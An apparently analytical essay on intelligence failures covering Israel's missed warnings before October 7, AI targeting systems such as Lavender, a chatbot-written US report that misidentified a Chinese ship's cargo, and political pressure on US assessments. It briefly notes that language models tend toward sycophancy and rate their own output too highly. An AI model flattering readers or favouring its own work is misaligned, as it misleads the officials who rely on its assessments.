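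Most senior officers thought the plan was something Hamas was building towards. Southern Command's worst-case scenario was an infiltration by about 70 attackers, but about 5,000 came. Ynet also reported that some officers who read the plan in the year before the attack did not realise how long Hamas had been working on it, because they did not know that its core dated from 2018. Herzi Halevi had run both military intelligence and Southern Command before becoming the army's chief of staff in January 2023, but he did not hear of Jericho Wall until after the war had begun.

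### Who gave warning, and who dismissed it

In July 2023, a non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200, known publicly as V., reported that elite Hamas battalions were practising the capture of Israeli villages twice a week. She called it "a plan designed to start a war". The Gaza Division's intelligence officer, Lieutenant Colonel Aryeh Amidror, told her this was a "completely imaginary scenario", according to The Jerusalem Post's *High Court clears publication of identity of Gaza Division intelligence officer*. When she raised the warning again in late September, he put off the discussion until after the holidays.

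The soldiers who watched the border cameras, nearly all young women, had seen the same preparations. They reported drones along the fence, men with maps studying its weak points, and attacks on a mock tank. A superior told them the men were farmers. Hanauer and Connell also write that a commander threatened to court-martial a sentry if she kept talking "nonsense".

Israel had the safeguards that reformers usually recommend. After 1973, military intelligence set up a devil's advocate office to dispute the prevailing view. Its head warned four times between 21 and 27 September 2023 that Hamas would soon start a confrontation, and senior officers ignored him. The army also appointed "red teams" to challenge its assumptions about Hamas. They reported at the end of September that Yahya Sinwar, the Hamas leader in Gaza, was behaving pragmatically and did not want to escalate.

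A few hours before the attack, several dozen Hamas members switched on Israeli SIM cards, which would give them reliable phone service inside Israel. Halevi and other commanders discussed this before dawn. Hamas had done the same in earlier exercises, so the commanders concluded that this was another one and left the border defences unchanged.

An exercise may have been the more likely explanation, but the harm from wrongly rejecting the other explanation also matters, as the American board argued about the 1983 war scare. If a needless alert does one unit of harm, and an alert before a real attack prevents a thousand units, then an alert is worth ordering whenever the chance of an attack is above one in a thousand. Frequent false alarms make soldiers careless, which raises that threshold, but probably not by enough to justify doing nothing. Meir Ohayon, a battalion commander who fought that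 day, said that with one hour's warning he could have closed the roads and put the villages' security squads on alert.

### What the inquiries found

The army published its own investigations in February 2025. It admitted a "fundamental misunderstanding" of Hamas that went back decades, according to Michigan Public's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025). Its investigators traced the surprise partly to a belief that military intelligence "knew everything". They blamed no individual and found no negligence among intelligence officers.

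One investigation concluded that nobody had detected any sign of the attack, "not even at the lowest intelligence level". This is hard to reconcile with V.'s emails. It might be true if it means only that nobody knew the date, but the army's own investigators also counted at least ten warning signs from the two years before the war.

A committee under a retired general, Sami Turgeman, reviewed the army's work and concluded that the army was surprised despite having good intelligence that should have prompted an alert, Israel National News reported. The new chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, then asked another retired general, Roni Numa, to find out how the army had handled the raid plan known as Jericho Wall. Zamir had himself come across the plan years earlier, when he headed Southern Command. Numa can examine officers but not politicians.

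### Did technology weaken Unit 8200?

According to Israel National News, Numa said in 2026 that he had been shocked to find "very serious people" in the units who believed speech-to-text software could replace listeners trained in Arabic. In his view, the software only converts the words, while a listener who knows the language and the culture can interpret what he hears.

The Washington Post reported in December 2024 that, by the time of the attack, 60 per cent of Unit 8200's staff worked in engineering and technology, twice the share a decade earlier, according to the summary in Misbar's *Investigation Uncovers Decade Long Use of Israel's Secretive AI System in Gaza* (2025). Under Yossi Sariel and other commanders, the unit had cut Arabic specialists and removed leaders who resisted AI. "The man was replaced by the machine," one former commander said. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF increases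 use of AI for Hamas target acquisition as war continues* (2024) adds that the unit lost its "culture of warning", in which even low-level analysts could easily brief top commanders.

Hamas members often said *batikh*, Arabic for watermelon, when they meant a bomb, and an internal audit found that the software could not tell the two meanings apart. According to the NZ Herald, a former senior officer complained that reports to the leadership did not indicate whether a finding came from an analyst or an AI system. A general who doubted a finding would therefore not have known whom to question.

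But most of the failure can be explained without machines. Unit 8200 obtained the plan, and V. understood it. An officer overruled her, with no software involved. She emailed her warnings, but they did not get past the middle ranks. A former commander of the unit said that its head on 7 October had never heard of Jericho Wall.

The unit had also stopped listening to much of Gaza. In 2021 officials cut the staff who covered it and paused collection at night and at weekends. The unit stopped intercepting Hamas's walkie-talkies because its commanders thought this was a waste of effort. Errors in transcription software can't explain what the unit missed in conversations it never recorded. The failure of 1973 was also very similar, and AI could not have caused it.

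The former commanders who blame AI also have a stake in the argument, since they may have lost it inside the unit. If AI had weakened the unit's analysis in general, its work on Hezbollah and Iran should have suffered too, but Israeli intelligence on both proved very good in 2024 and 2025. This suggests that priorities mattered more than technology, but it doesn't settle the question, because those successes consisted largely of finding people and weapons. Israel was good at that in Gaza too, where it knew the locations of many tunnels and rocket launchers but failed to understand what Hamas intended to do with them.

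Confidence in technology probably did more damage. Israel had built a $1.5 billion border barrier with sensors and remote-controlled machine guns, so the army kept fewer troops behind it. Hamas destroyed the sensors or cut their power at the start of the attack. Machines may also have made the staff cuts easier to defend, though commanders who wanted more people working on Iran might have made them anyway.

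The machine did not create the error about Hamas's intentions, and there is little evidence that it passed the error on. Netanyahu came closest to using a machine as an excuse. At a meeting in July 2024, he told the families of sentries whom Hamas had killed or kidnapped that the sentries' reports should have reached "someplace that operates the systems" but had not. He added that his son had called such reports "pure gold" that never went into a database. Hanauer and Connell agree that the army circulated reports badly. But a missing database does not explain why officers rejected the warnings they did receive. Ynet also reported that Netanyahu himself had learned of the plan in 2018.

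Unit 8200 continued to develop AI after the attack, recruiting Israelis with experience at Google, Meta and Microsoft to help build its own language model, according to +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*.

### How software made targets in Gaza

The Israeli army used one system, the Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew), to find buildings to bomb, and another, Lavender, to find people. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* explains that a third system, Where's Daddy?, tracked people on Lavender's list and alerted the army when they went home, often to their families.

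Little is certain about the Gospel's data. Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, writes that outside experts think it uses drone footage, intercepted communications, other surveillance and patterns of behaviour. More is known about Lavender, because six Israeli intelligence officers described it anonymously to the journalist Yuval Abraham. Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, gives roughly this procedure:

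1. The army supplied data on people it already knew to be members of the armed wings of Hamas and a smaller group, Palestinian Islamic Jihad.
2. The program learned what these people had in common. They might belong to a chat group with a known militant, for example, or often change their phone or address.
3. It then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant.
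4. Commanders chose a cutoff, and people who scored above it became potential targets.
5. An officer approved the name, and the army looked for the person's home.

The list grew to as many as 37,000 people. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90 per cent of them correct. Commanders then gave officers sweeping permission to use the list without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the machine had picked someone.

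One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the target was a man. At that rate, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days. The check catches the program's mistake when it has picked a woman, because the armed groups had no women in such roles, but not when it has mistaken a man for a militant, perhaps because he was using a militant's old phone. If the error rate in the sample held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake, and nobody outside the army knows how many of them it attacked.

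### "That made it easier"

An officer who used Lavender told Abraham that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He said that everyone there had lost people on 7 October, and that the machine "did it coldly", which "made it easier".

His argument has some force, since a grieving analyst may well judge worse than a formula. But the formula only replaced the analyst's judgement about who was a militant. People who were just as angry still decided how many militants to kill and how many bystanders could die with them. Abraham's report also quotes an officer who felt he had "zero added-value as a human" beyond stamping his approval. Neither speaker made the usual excuse that the machine was responsible, but it seems to have relieved them of some of the weight of the decision while they were making it.

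The officers' short checks look like automation bias, but commanders had told them they could rely on the list. Responsibility therefore lies mainly with the officers' superiors, as in the case of the Patriot crew that hit the Tornado.

The army denied much of this, telling the press in April 2024 that it used no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine every target independently. It later told the Washington Post that its tools had "minimized collateral damage" and made a "human-led process" more accurate.

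Both sides agree that a person approved each target, but they dispute how carefully. Records of how long officers spent on each name and how often they rejected one would do much to settle this, but the army has not published any.

### Who set the cutoff

One officer told Abraham that the number of targets kept changing because it depended on "where you set the bar" for being a Hamas operative. When commanders defined "operative" more broadly, the program began to pick out police officers and civil defence workers. Moving the cutoff can change the list of targets even when the software stays the same.

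| Cutoff | People listed | Militants among them | Listed by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 (5%) |
| 80 | 25,000 | 21,500 | 3,500 (14%) |
| 70 | 50,000 | 31,500 | 18,500 (37%) |

So an error rate of 10 per cent applies to the software at only one cutoff. It also depends on who counts as a militant. If the army's definition includes a policeman, the army does not count his name as an error, whatever his legal status.

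The limit on civilian deaths probably mattered even more. Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and sometimes more than 100 for a senior commander. The army replied that it assesses each strike individually and does not attack when it expects excessive harm to civilians. If the sources are right, 100 strikes on junior militants could have killed up to 1,500 civilians under a limit of 15. At an error rate of 10 per cent, ten of the 100 targets would also have been wrongly chosen. A perfect version of Lavender would have spared those ten, and the neighbours and families at their addresses, but the other 90 strikes could still have killed up to 1,350 civilians.

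This is the best reason to think that commanders' thresholds did more harm than the software's mistakes. But the software still mattered, because a loose rule does much more damage when a machine can supply enough names to apply it to. Before the war, according to Abraham, the army attacked militants in their homes only if they were senior, and staff checked each one at length. Staff could not have done this for tens of thousands of junior members. The Gospel had a similar effect on buildings, since it could reportedly produce 100 targets a day.

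It is also fairly clear that commanders wanted longer lists. One officer recalled superiors shouting, "Bring us more targets." These officers said that people who wanted a longer list could get one by lowering the cutoff. No one has shown that people could similarly get the results they wanted by changing the weights in the Vietnam hamlet ratings.

If the software stored every score with the cutoff in force that day, its records could in principle show who did this and when. Kreps warns that without reliable logs, commanders can't explain why a strike happened or whether it was lawful. It is not publicly known whether the army kept such logs.

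### Who answered for the failures

The heads of the military services involved in the surprise gave up their posts:

- **Aharon Haliva**, who ran military intelligence, wrote ten days after the attack that he bore "full responsibility" for the failure to warn. He resigned in April 2024.
- **Yossi Sariel** resigned as commander of Unit 8200 in September 2024.
- **Herzi Halevi** announced his resignation as chief of staff in January 2025 and left in March.

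In November 2025 Zamir ruled that several officers bore command responsibility. That led to a review of Amidror's position, and in September 2026 the army confirmed that it had discharged him. He does not fit Elish's moral crumple zone, because he had real control and could have passed V.'s warning on. Her emails were important evidence of what he had known. They helped hold an officer accountable, as people hope machine logs will, though it took almost three years.

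This is more accountability than followed the errors over Iraq, but almost everyone held accountable has been a soldier. No officer is publicly known to have been punished for how the army used Lavender or the Gospel.

Netanyahu stayed in office and opposed a state commission of inquiry, which would have broad investigative powers and be independent of politicians. His coalition instead proposed a bill to create a six-member committee. The bill passed its first reading in July 2026 while the opposition boycotted the vote (Ettinger, 2026, *Oct. 7 political inquiry bill passes first reading as opposition boycotts*). Later that month the government told the High Court that it had not had time to finish the legislation, and argued that the judges should not rule while the inquiry was an election issue (Bandel, 2026, *Government tells High Court it ‘didn’t have time’ to pass October 7*).

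The election on 27 October 2026 gave neither side a clear majority. On 25 November the new parliament voted 65 to 50 for a bill to set up a state commission of inquiry into the attack, according to The Straits Times' *Israeli lawmakers advance Bill for Oct 7 attack commission inquiry* (2026). The commission would have five members and publish an interim report within a year. i24NEWS's *Eisenkot advances October 7 state inquiry bill amid unity government talks* (2026) reported that the commission would examine Netanyahu's part in the events before the attack, and that the bill's sponsors have rejected demands from his party, Likud, over the commission's scope and membership. Miri Regev, a Likud minister, accused the sponsors of wanting to investigate "our brave and heroic soldiers".

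The bill comes from Gadi Eisenkot's party. He is trying to form a government while Netanyahu stays on as caretaker. Eisenkot was the army's chief of staff in 2018, when the first version of the plan arrived, so a thorough commission would have to question him too. The bill needs three more readings.

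## AI-written assessments in US intelligence agencies

In the spring of 2026, during the US war on Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. An intelligence report said the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had produced the report with a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. Officials discovered the error when military aircraft were already in the air.

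At least two US agencies have publicly said that AI has produced entire intelligence products for them. One labels these products for its readers, but the officers who nearly boarded the ship had a report that looked like any other.

### What the agencies use

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) analyses satellite images and maps. In June 2025 its director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said that a template around each AI-generated product now carries the words "machine-generated GEOINT", short for geospatial intelligence. He wanted commanders, the defence secretary and the president to know when a product "has not been touched by human hands", according to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*. The label also shows whether software interpreted the image or only sent out the product. Software writes the label from information in the product. Whitworth suggested that NGA was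 the first of the eighteen members of the American intelligence community to do this routinely.

The models have a harder task than an automated passport check. Whitworth told The Cipher Brief that a traveller's face fills about 80 per cent of the picture at such a check, while the objects his agency looks for fill about 0.02 per cent. Someone may also have hidden the object on purpose. As a sign of progress, he said the delay in running images through the models had fallen by 80 per cent in a year. That figure measures speed and not accuracy, just as the number of bombing missions in Vietnam did not measure security.

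Whitworth also said that a person may need to double-check the software when the subject is targeting, warning of an attack or safe navigation. That should leave only less important products unchecked, but it's hard to know in advance which those are. A routine count of aircraft at a base can become evidence of an attack a week later.

According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), CIA deputy director Michael Ellis said in a speech on 9 April 2026 that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. The agency had run more than 300 AI projects the year before. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) described the report as written "without human involvement", and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* called it "fully autonomous". These descriptions may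 go further than Ellis did. Even if AI wrote the entire text, an analyst who chose the question, read the report and decided to send it would have been involved. Defense One's account of the speech does not mention the report's subject or who checked it.

Ellis expects AI "coworkers" in all of the CIA's analytic platforms within two years, and he expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. The coworkers will flag trends, edit for clarity, compare drafts with the agency's professional standards and help draft key judgements. "It won't do the thinking for our analysts," he said. That is hard to reconcile with AI helping to draft key judgements, which are the conclusions at the front of an assessment and may be all a busy president reads. The analyst can still reject a draft conclusion, but she has to argue against text already on her screen. According to Government Executive's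 *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), humans would "still be looped into the process", a phrase that doesn't specify how much they would check.

### The report on the Chinese ship

The account of the ship comes from Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, who relied on four anonymous sources for their CNN story. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) summarises it in some detail:

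1. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The information came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii.
2. The chatbot combined public sources with classified intercepts and drew the wrong conclusion about the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again, this time to put the finding into the standard format of an intelligence report, and circulated it.
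4. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel got ready to board.
5. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, found the chatbot's mistake and called the boarding off.

CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The decision to cancel fits the first claim, but the second is the source's guess about how China would have reacted, and Beijing might have only protested furiously. Still, the United States came close to using force against a nuclear power's ship because of a mistake that a closer reading uncovered.

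Nobody is known to have asked for this answer, so it does not look like politicization. The third step seems to best explain why people believed it. Schuler (2026) points out in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Readers have long had some reason to trust that format, because someone who had filled in all the usual sections had probably spent hours with the evidence. A language model can fill them in within seconds, so the format no longer shows that anyone has studied the evidence.

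An analyst typed the question that produced this report and sent out the result, so NGA's phrase "no human hands" would not have described it. But apparently nobody checked the claim before it went out. Mixed reports like this may be more dangerous than fully automated ones, because the analyst's name gives readers a reason to trust a finding she did not make.

It is not publicly known whether anyone has been held accountable for the mistake. The one-line summary of The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) said that an analyst had misidentified the cargo, but the article itself said that the chatbot had. The analyst is an obvious candidate for Elish's moral crumple zone, but did control whether to check the manifest before circulating the report. The analyst's superiors were also partly responsible. In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth,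 had published a strategy to make the military an "AI-first" force, and CNN found that the armed forces and intelligence agencies had no single standard for verifying AI output.

Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked in September for inspectors general to investigate this case and a strike on Minab in Iran. Their letter attributes the report on the ship to the Pacific branch, but CNN's sources placed the analyst at Special Operations Command, so an investigator would first have to establish which office issued it. According to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), the senators also wrote that professional standards should ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No agency could meet that standard, just as none could guarantee reports free of human errors. A more practical rule would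 require a person to check the original evidence before anyone uses force based on a report.

One part of the story supports the idea that machine analysis leaves a useful record. Once officials looked, they traced the error to a particular step early enough to stop the operation. By contrast, the CIA didn't withdraw the reports from Curveball, the source of the claims about Iraq's mobile laboratories, until more than a year after the invasion. It isn't clear whether the officials who traced the error found it in a log or simply asked the analyst.

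### How a language model drafts an assessment

An analyst might ask a model whether a neighbouring army is about to invade an ally. Agencies do not publish how their systems work, but a typical one would retrieve reports, summarise and weigh them, and give a confidence level for its answer.

A common method of retrieving passages from an archive converts each one into a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar numbers. It does the same with the analyst's question and fetches the passages whose numbers are closest. Suppose the archive holds 40 relevant reports, of which 30 describe preparations for an invasion and ten describe a training exercise without mentioning invasion. If the analyst asks for "signs of an invasion" and the program fetches the 20 closest passages, all 20 may come from the first group. The model then receives none of the reports on the exercise,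 although they make up a quarter of the relevant reports. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a study for Britain's Alan Turing Institute, compares this to searching the same haystack repeatedly while ignoring the rest of the field. An enemy could also plant documents for the program to find. Fortune (2024) called intelligence a "trade steeped in deception" and observed that nobody had designed generative AI for it.

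Of the four steps, retrieval can leave the best record. A log can show the question, the passages the program fetched, and their order. With that log and a copy of the archive, an investigator could establish that the model never received the reports on the exercise, whereas no one can reconstruct which files a human analyst skipped.

A model that summarises intelligence reports may then summarise the summaries, and each round can drop a doubt about a source. If each round keeps a given caveat 90% of the time, three rounds keep it about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). People also drop caveats, as the public version of the 2002 estimate on Iraq showed, but software that keeps the original reports can list the caveats missing from the final summary.

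The model has to weigh which reports matter and whether they point to an invasion or a military exercise. It may count three reports from one informant as three independent sources, unless the system tracks where each report came from. The record of this step is also the weakest, because the model's explanation of its reasoning may be inaccurate. Running the model again without one of the reports is a better way to find out what the assessment depended on. If removing a single intercept reverses the conclusion, the assessment depended on that intercept, regardless of the model's explanation.

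American standards separate the likelihood of an event from the analysts' confidence in their own judgement. Analysts may call an invasion "likely" but have low confidence in that judgement because it rests on one source. A language model can write both phrases without having calculated anything. An agency can test a model's likelihood terms against what happened. If a model has called 200 past events "very likely", which means 80 to 95 per cent, then between 160 and 190 of them should have happened. If only 120 did, or 60 per cent, the model has been overstating the likelihood.

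Agencies could run this test far more quickly on a model than on a human analyst, who may make a few dozen such forecasts in a year. But old crises make poor test cases because the model may have learned from its training data how they ended. A fair test requires forecasts about future events, and those take time to collect.

### Checking drafts against the standards

The standards come from Intelligence Community Directive 203, the rules for American analysts described at the start. Software that compares drafts with these rules could be one of the more valuable things the CIA is building, because it would apply the same checks to every draft, even when reviewers are tired. But it can check a draft's text much better than the judgement behind it.

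| The directive's demand | What software can check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the sources | Each claim has a citation, and the cited report contains the claim | Whether the source is lying |
| Express uncertainty | The draft uses the defined terms correctly | Whether 70 per cent is the right figure |
| Consider alternatives | The draft discusses another explanation | Whether anyone took it seriously |
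| Keep out policy preferences | The wording changed after a superior's comment, if the system stores drafts | Why it changed |

The checks would be worth having for the first row alone, because they could have flagged the claims of a known fabricator that stayed in circulation before the Iraq war. In the third row, the same technology may make things worse. A model trained on thousands of finished assessments can add a competent paragraph on alternatives to any draft, even if its author considered none. The draft then passes, and the reader is reassured without good reason. Political independence is the hardest to judge from a text, and language models are themselves prone to sycophancy.

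Language models tend to rate their own output too highly, so a CIA system that both drafts key judgements and grades drafts might favour its own. Using one company's model to write and another's to review would help somewhat, though models from different companies have learned from much of the same text. Ellis wants several suppliers for a different reason. After Anthropic refused to loosen restrictions on how the government could use its models, he said the CIA could not let "the whims of a single company" constrain it.

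### How good the work is

Nobody has published an accuracy rate for the CIA's drafts or NGA's automatic products, but Hughes and colleagues give general reasons for caution. A model trained for one purpose may not perform as expected on new material, and errors can build up when one model works on another's output. This happened on a small scale in the report on the Chinese ship, where the second use of AI repeated the mistake from the first and made it look more official.

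They also warn of a loop in which a biased model influences what an agency collects. If the model directs satellites towards bases already under suspicion, they will bring back more pictures of those bases, and the model's assessments may become more confident without any new evidence of the enemy's intentions. According to Gordievsky, the KGB created a similar loop when it asked its officers for signs of war and treated their reports as confirmation.

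A model only has to improve analysts' work to be useful to an agency, even if it does not equal the agency's best analyst. Whether it helps depends partly on the analyst, who has to know the subject better than the model does to notice an irrelevant answer. Hughes and colleagues caution that analysts may not always know the subject better. An agency could test whether the model helps by giving the same questions to analysts with and without it and comparing their reports.

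A draft can also hide a gap in the search. If it says, "There is no evidence of troop movements near the border," the model may have searched the satellite reports and found nothing, or it may have failed to open the folder containing them. A president would find the sentence reassuring in either case. A log of failed searches would be a simple safeguard because it would show the failures even if the draft left them out.

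AI also offers considerable benefits. Hughes and her colleagues cite a 2019 American study which estimated that AI could save an analyst more than 45 days a year, about a fifth of a working year, on tasks such as transcription and research. The estimate predates today's language models. Wider coverage may matter even more than saved time. British standards require assessments to be comprehensive, and Hughes and her colleagues argue persuasively that an agency which refuses to use AI may now be breaking that rule, because its analysts cannot read all the material it collects. Israel's Unit 8200 stopped collecting intelligence on much of Gaza at night and at weekends because it lacked staff, and even mediocre software might have been better than having nobody on duty.

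Consistency is a less clear advantage. Software treats every draft the same way, so it also repeats its mistakes. In 2002 the State Department's analysts could dissent on Iraq's nuclear programme because they had reached their own view of the evidence. If every agency drafted with the same model, such dissents might become rarer, and agreement between agencies would be weaker evidence that they were right. Models also go out of date. Hughes and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which machine-learning models got worse over time in 91 per cent of cases, as new data diverged from what they had learned. War changes the data quickly, which is a reason to retest models during a war, even though there is little time to do so.

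### How senior readers treat it

Hughes and colleagues also studied the people who read the assessments. Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation, which produces assessments for the government, commissioned the work with GCHQ, the electronic intelligence agency. Between June 2023 and January 2024 the researchers reviewed earlier studies and held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They then put 16 senior officials through a simulated election-security crisis. The officials received assessments that supposedly drew on a machine-learning system and discussed what to do. The researchers had invented the system's results.

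The officials wanted a high level of assurance about a system's performance and security before acting on its results. They trusted AI more to detect an event than to explain its cause. They were more willing to believe an AI finding when non-AI sources that they could interpret themselves supported it. The officials' technical knowledge varied greatly.

These instincts are sensible, because someone can usually check whether a convoy has moved, whereas why it moved is a matter of judgement, as it was with the airliner over the Persian Gulf. But officials may not behave this way in a real crisis. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that people who know they are being observed may change their behaviour, and an official in front of researchers has good reason to appear careful. In the West Point experiment, where answers counted and time was short, cadets followed advice about equally often whether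 it came from an AI or a human. The British exercise also concerned a system that sorts data into categories. Officials might have been less resistant to a model that writes persuasive paragraphs.

Readers can exercise this kind of caution only if they know that AI was involved. A label like NGA's would have given the officers who prepared to board the Chinese ship a reason to ask for a second source, but they had no such warning. Even with a label, corroboration can mislead. If one program transcribed the intercept and another identified the cargo in a photograph, the two findings may look independent but share a flaw, or one may have relied on the other.

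Hughes and colleagues recommend shared terms for the limits of AI findings and guidance on when an assessment must mention AI. They would leave technical detail out of the main text and supply it on request. They also propose short, optional expert briefings for decision-makers immediately before high-stakes meetings. Making the briefings optional is a weakness, because a minister who already likes the assessment is the most likely to skip them.

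The study also describes how AI could strengthen existing biases in readers and analysts. One is anchoring, or relying too heavily on the first piece of information. If an AI report warns of an imminent attack, leaders may keep fearing one after human analysts conclude that the risk is lower. Another is confirmation bias. When a tool returns the expected answer in seconds, an analyst has less reason to spend hours looking for a different one.

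### Delegation and speed

The CIA's in-house journal took up some of these issues in September 2026. Martin describes intelligence as work that leaders delegate because they lack the capacity to do it themselves. They therefore can't check the work either, and have to rely on an analyst who can defend it. An analyst who passes the work to a model delegates it a second time. The leader agreed to the first delegation but may not know about the second, and if the analyst can't explain the model's conclusion, the leader has nobody in the room who can.

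Two other contributors disagree about the pace of change. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, fears that the agencies will become obsolete before they notice. He wants radical changes in how they work because the people they serve now expect more. Edmondson, a senior analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence, has nearly the opposite worry. In *Judgment Under Tempo*, he argues that digital platforms reward work that is fast and easy to read, which gradually makes deep understanding and restraint harder to sustain. This effect is unintended and "rarely" shows up as an immediate error.

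A rough calculation suggests why Edmondson's worry is serious even if Schlickenmaier is right about the need for speed. Suppose an analyst takes eight hours to write a report, and a model drafts it in ten minutes with 60 citations. If checking each citation against the original takes four minutes, checking them all takes four hours.

| | Drafting | Checking | Total | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
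| Analyst alone | 8 h | – | 8 h | – |
| Model, with every citation checked | 10 min | 4 h | 4 h 10 min | 3 h 50 min |
| Model, with no check | 10 min | – | 10 min | 7 h 50 min |

The careful analyst still saves almost half a day, but more than half of the possible saving comes from not checking the AI's output. A manager who counts reports will see only that the analyst who doesn't check is 25 times as productive as the one who does. Hughes and colleagues warn that checking AI output by hand could take as much time as the AI saves.

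People noticed the error about the Chinese ship because aircraft took off. If analysts slowly lose the habit of doubting their drafts, there may be no such event to reveal it. An agency could test for this by planting false claims in some of the drafts its analysts receive and counting how many they catch before and after a year of working with AI.

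## Political pressure on US assessments since 2025, and whether a model would resist it

In March 2025 President Donald Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act of 1798 to deport people accused of belonging to Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. The law covers citizens of a country that is at war with the United States or invading it, so Trump declared that the gang was acting at the direction of Venezuela's government. US intelligence agencies had concluded 17 days earlier that the government was not directing the gang.

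Two officials responsible for that assessment lost their jobs in May. In August the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) lost his job after his analysts doubted Trump's claims about a strike on Iran. In March 2026 a senior intelligence official resigned over the new war on Iran, saying Iran had posed no imminent threat. A language model has no job to lose, so it might be harder to intimidate. But officials can choose the model, write its instructions and discard drafts they dislike.

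### The memo on Tren de Aragua

The White House asked for the assessment in early 2025, while preparing the deportations. The National Intelligence Council, the senior analysts who write joint assessments for the agencies, delivered it on 26 February. The version that later became public, the council's *Venezuela* (2025), describes the gang as a loose collection of small cells. According to CSIS's *What’s Normal—and What’s Not—About ODNI’s Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment*, analysts also cited Venezuelan police action against the gang, which they believed Nicolás Maduro's government saw as a threat.

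The FBI partly disagreed. Its analysts accepted that Maduro's government was not directing the gang, but thought some Venezuelan officials were helping its members reach the United States. They relied on statements from detained migrants. Most other agencies did not believe these statements, because the migrants had reasons to lie and nobody had found the messages or payments that such help should have left behind.

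The New York Times revealed the assessment on 20 March. Four days later Joe Kent, chief of staff to the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, told the council to "rethink" it and produce a version that reflected "basic common sense". Savage, Barnes and Haberman, who reported on his emails for the Times, quote another from 3 April asking for rewriting "so this document is not used against the DNI or POTUS", meaning Gabbard and the president. Kent also wanted more about former president Biden's border policies, which he blamed for letting the gang in.

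Michael Collins, the council's acting head, started a new assessment and accepted some of Kent's edits. The final version of 7 April kept the main judgement, that Maduro's government "probably does not have a policy of cooperating" with the gang and was not directing its operations in the United States. Kent was reportedly happy with it and had it declassified. It became public on 5 May after a freedom of information request. About a week later Gabbard dismissed Collins and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof.

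Gabbard's deputy chief of staff called the two fired officials "Biden holdovers" and said they had lost their jobs "because they politicized intelligence", according to Defense One's *US spy chief fires intelligence leaders who disputed Trump’s Venezuela-gang claims* (2025). Axios' *Read* (2025) reported that Gabbard had accused leakers of twisting assessments to undermine the president's agenda. Her office called Reuters' timeline of Kent's intervention "false and fabricated". Kent's defenders said he had only wanted the document to show more of what the agencies knew. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, thought Gabbard was purging officials over a report the administration found inconvenient.

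Kent wrote in his emails that he was asking because opponents might use the document against Trump. He also conceded in one of them that Venezuela might not be "specifically tasking or enabling" the gang, which was the point in dispute. The emails make it less convincing that he had a sensible reason, such as CSIS's suggestion that he might have wanted analysts to consider new interviews with migrants, almost four weeks after the first version.

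Some critics have overstated their case too. Curlee and Feinberg (2026) write in *Gradually, and Then Suddenly* that Collins refused to rethink the assessment and that Gabbard then had him walked out. The emails show a more cooperative Collins, who negotiated over the text but kept its conclusion. This episode fits Pillar's view that open pressure often fails. The dismissals may do more harm to later assessments, because analysts now know that the people in charge of this one were dismissed.

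### The damage to Iran's nuclear sites

In June 2025 American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. Within days the press obtained a preliminary assessment by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). The agency's analysts thought the bombing had set Iran's nuclear programme back by only a few months, according to The Washington Times (2025). Trump called this "flat out wrong" and insisted that the strikes had "completely destroyed" the sites, as Saudi Gazette's *Pentagon fires intelligence chief after Iran attack assessment* (2025) reported. CIA director John Ratcliffe supported him, citing newer intelligence that Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities.

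A first estimate of damage to buried buildings can easily be wrong, and the administration could fairly point out that this one was preliminary. The two sides may also have been answering different questions. Bombs can wreck a facility that takes years to rebuild but leave the country able to resume some of the work elsewhere within months. If so, it was unfair to call the analysts' answer "flat out wrong".

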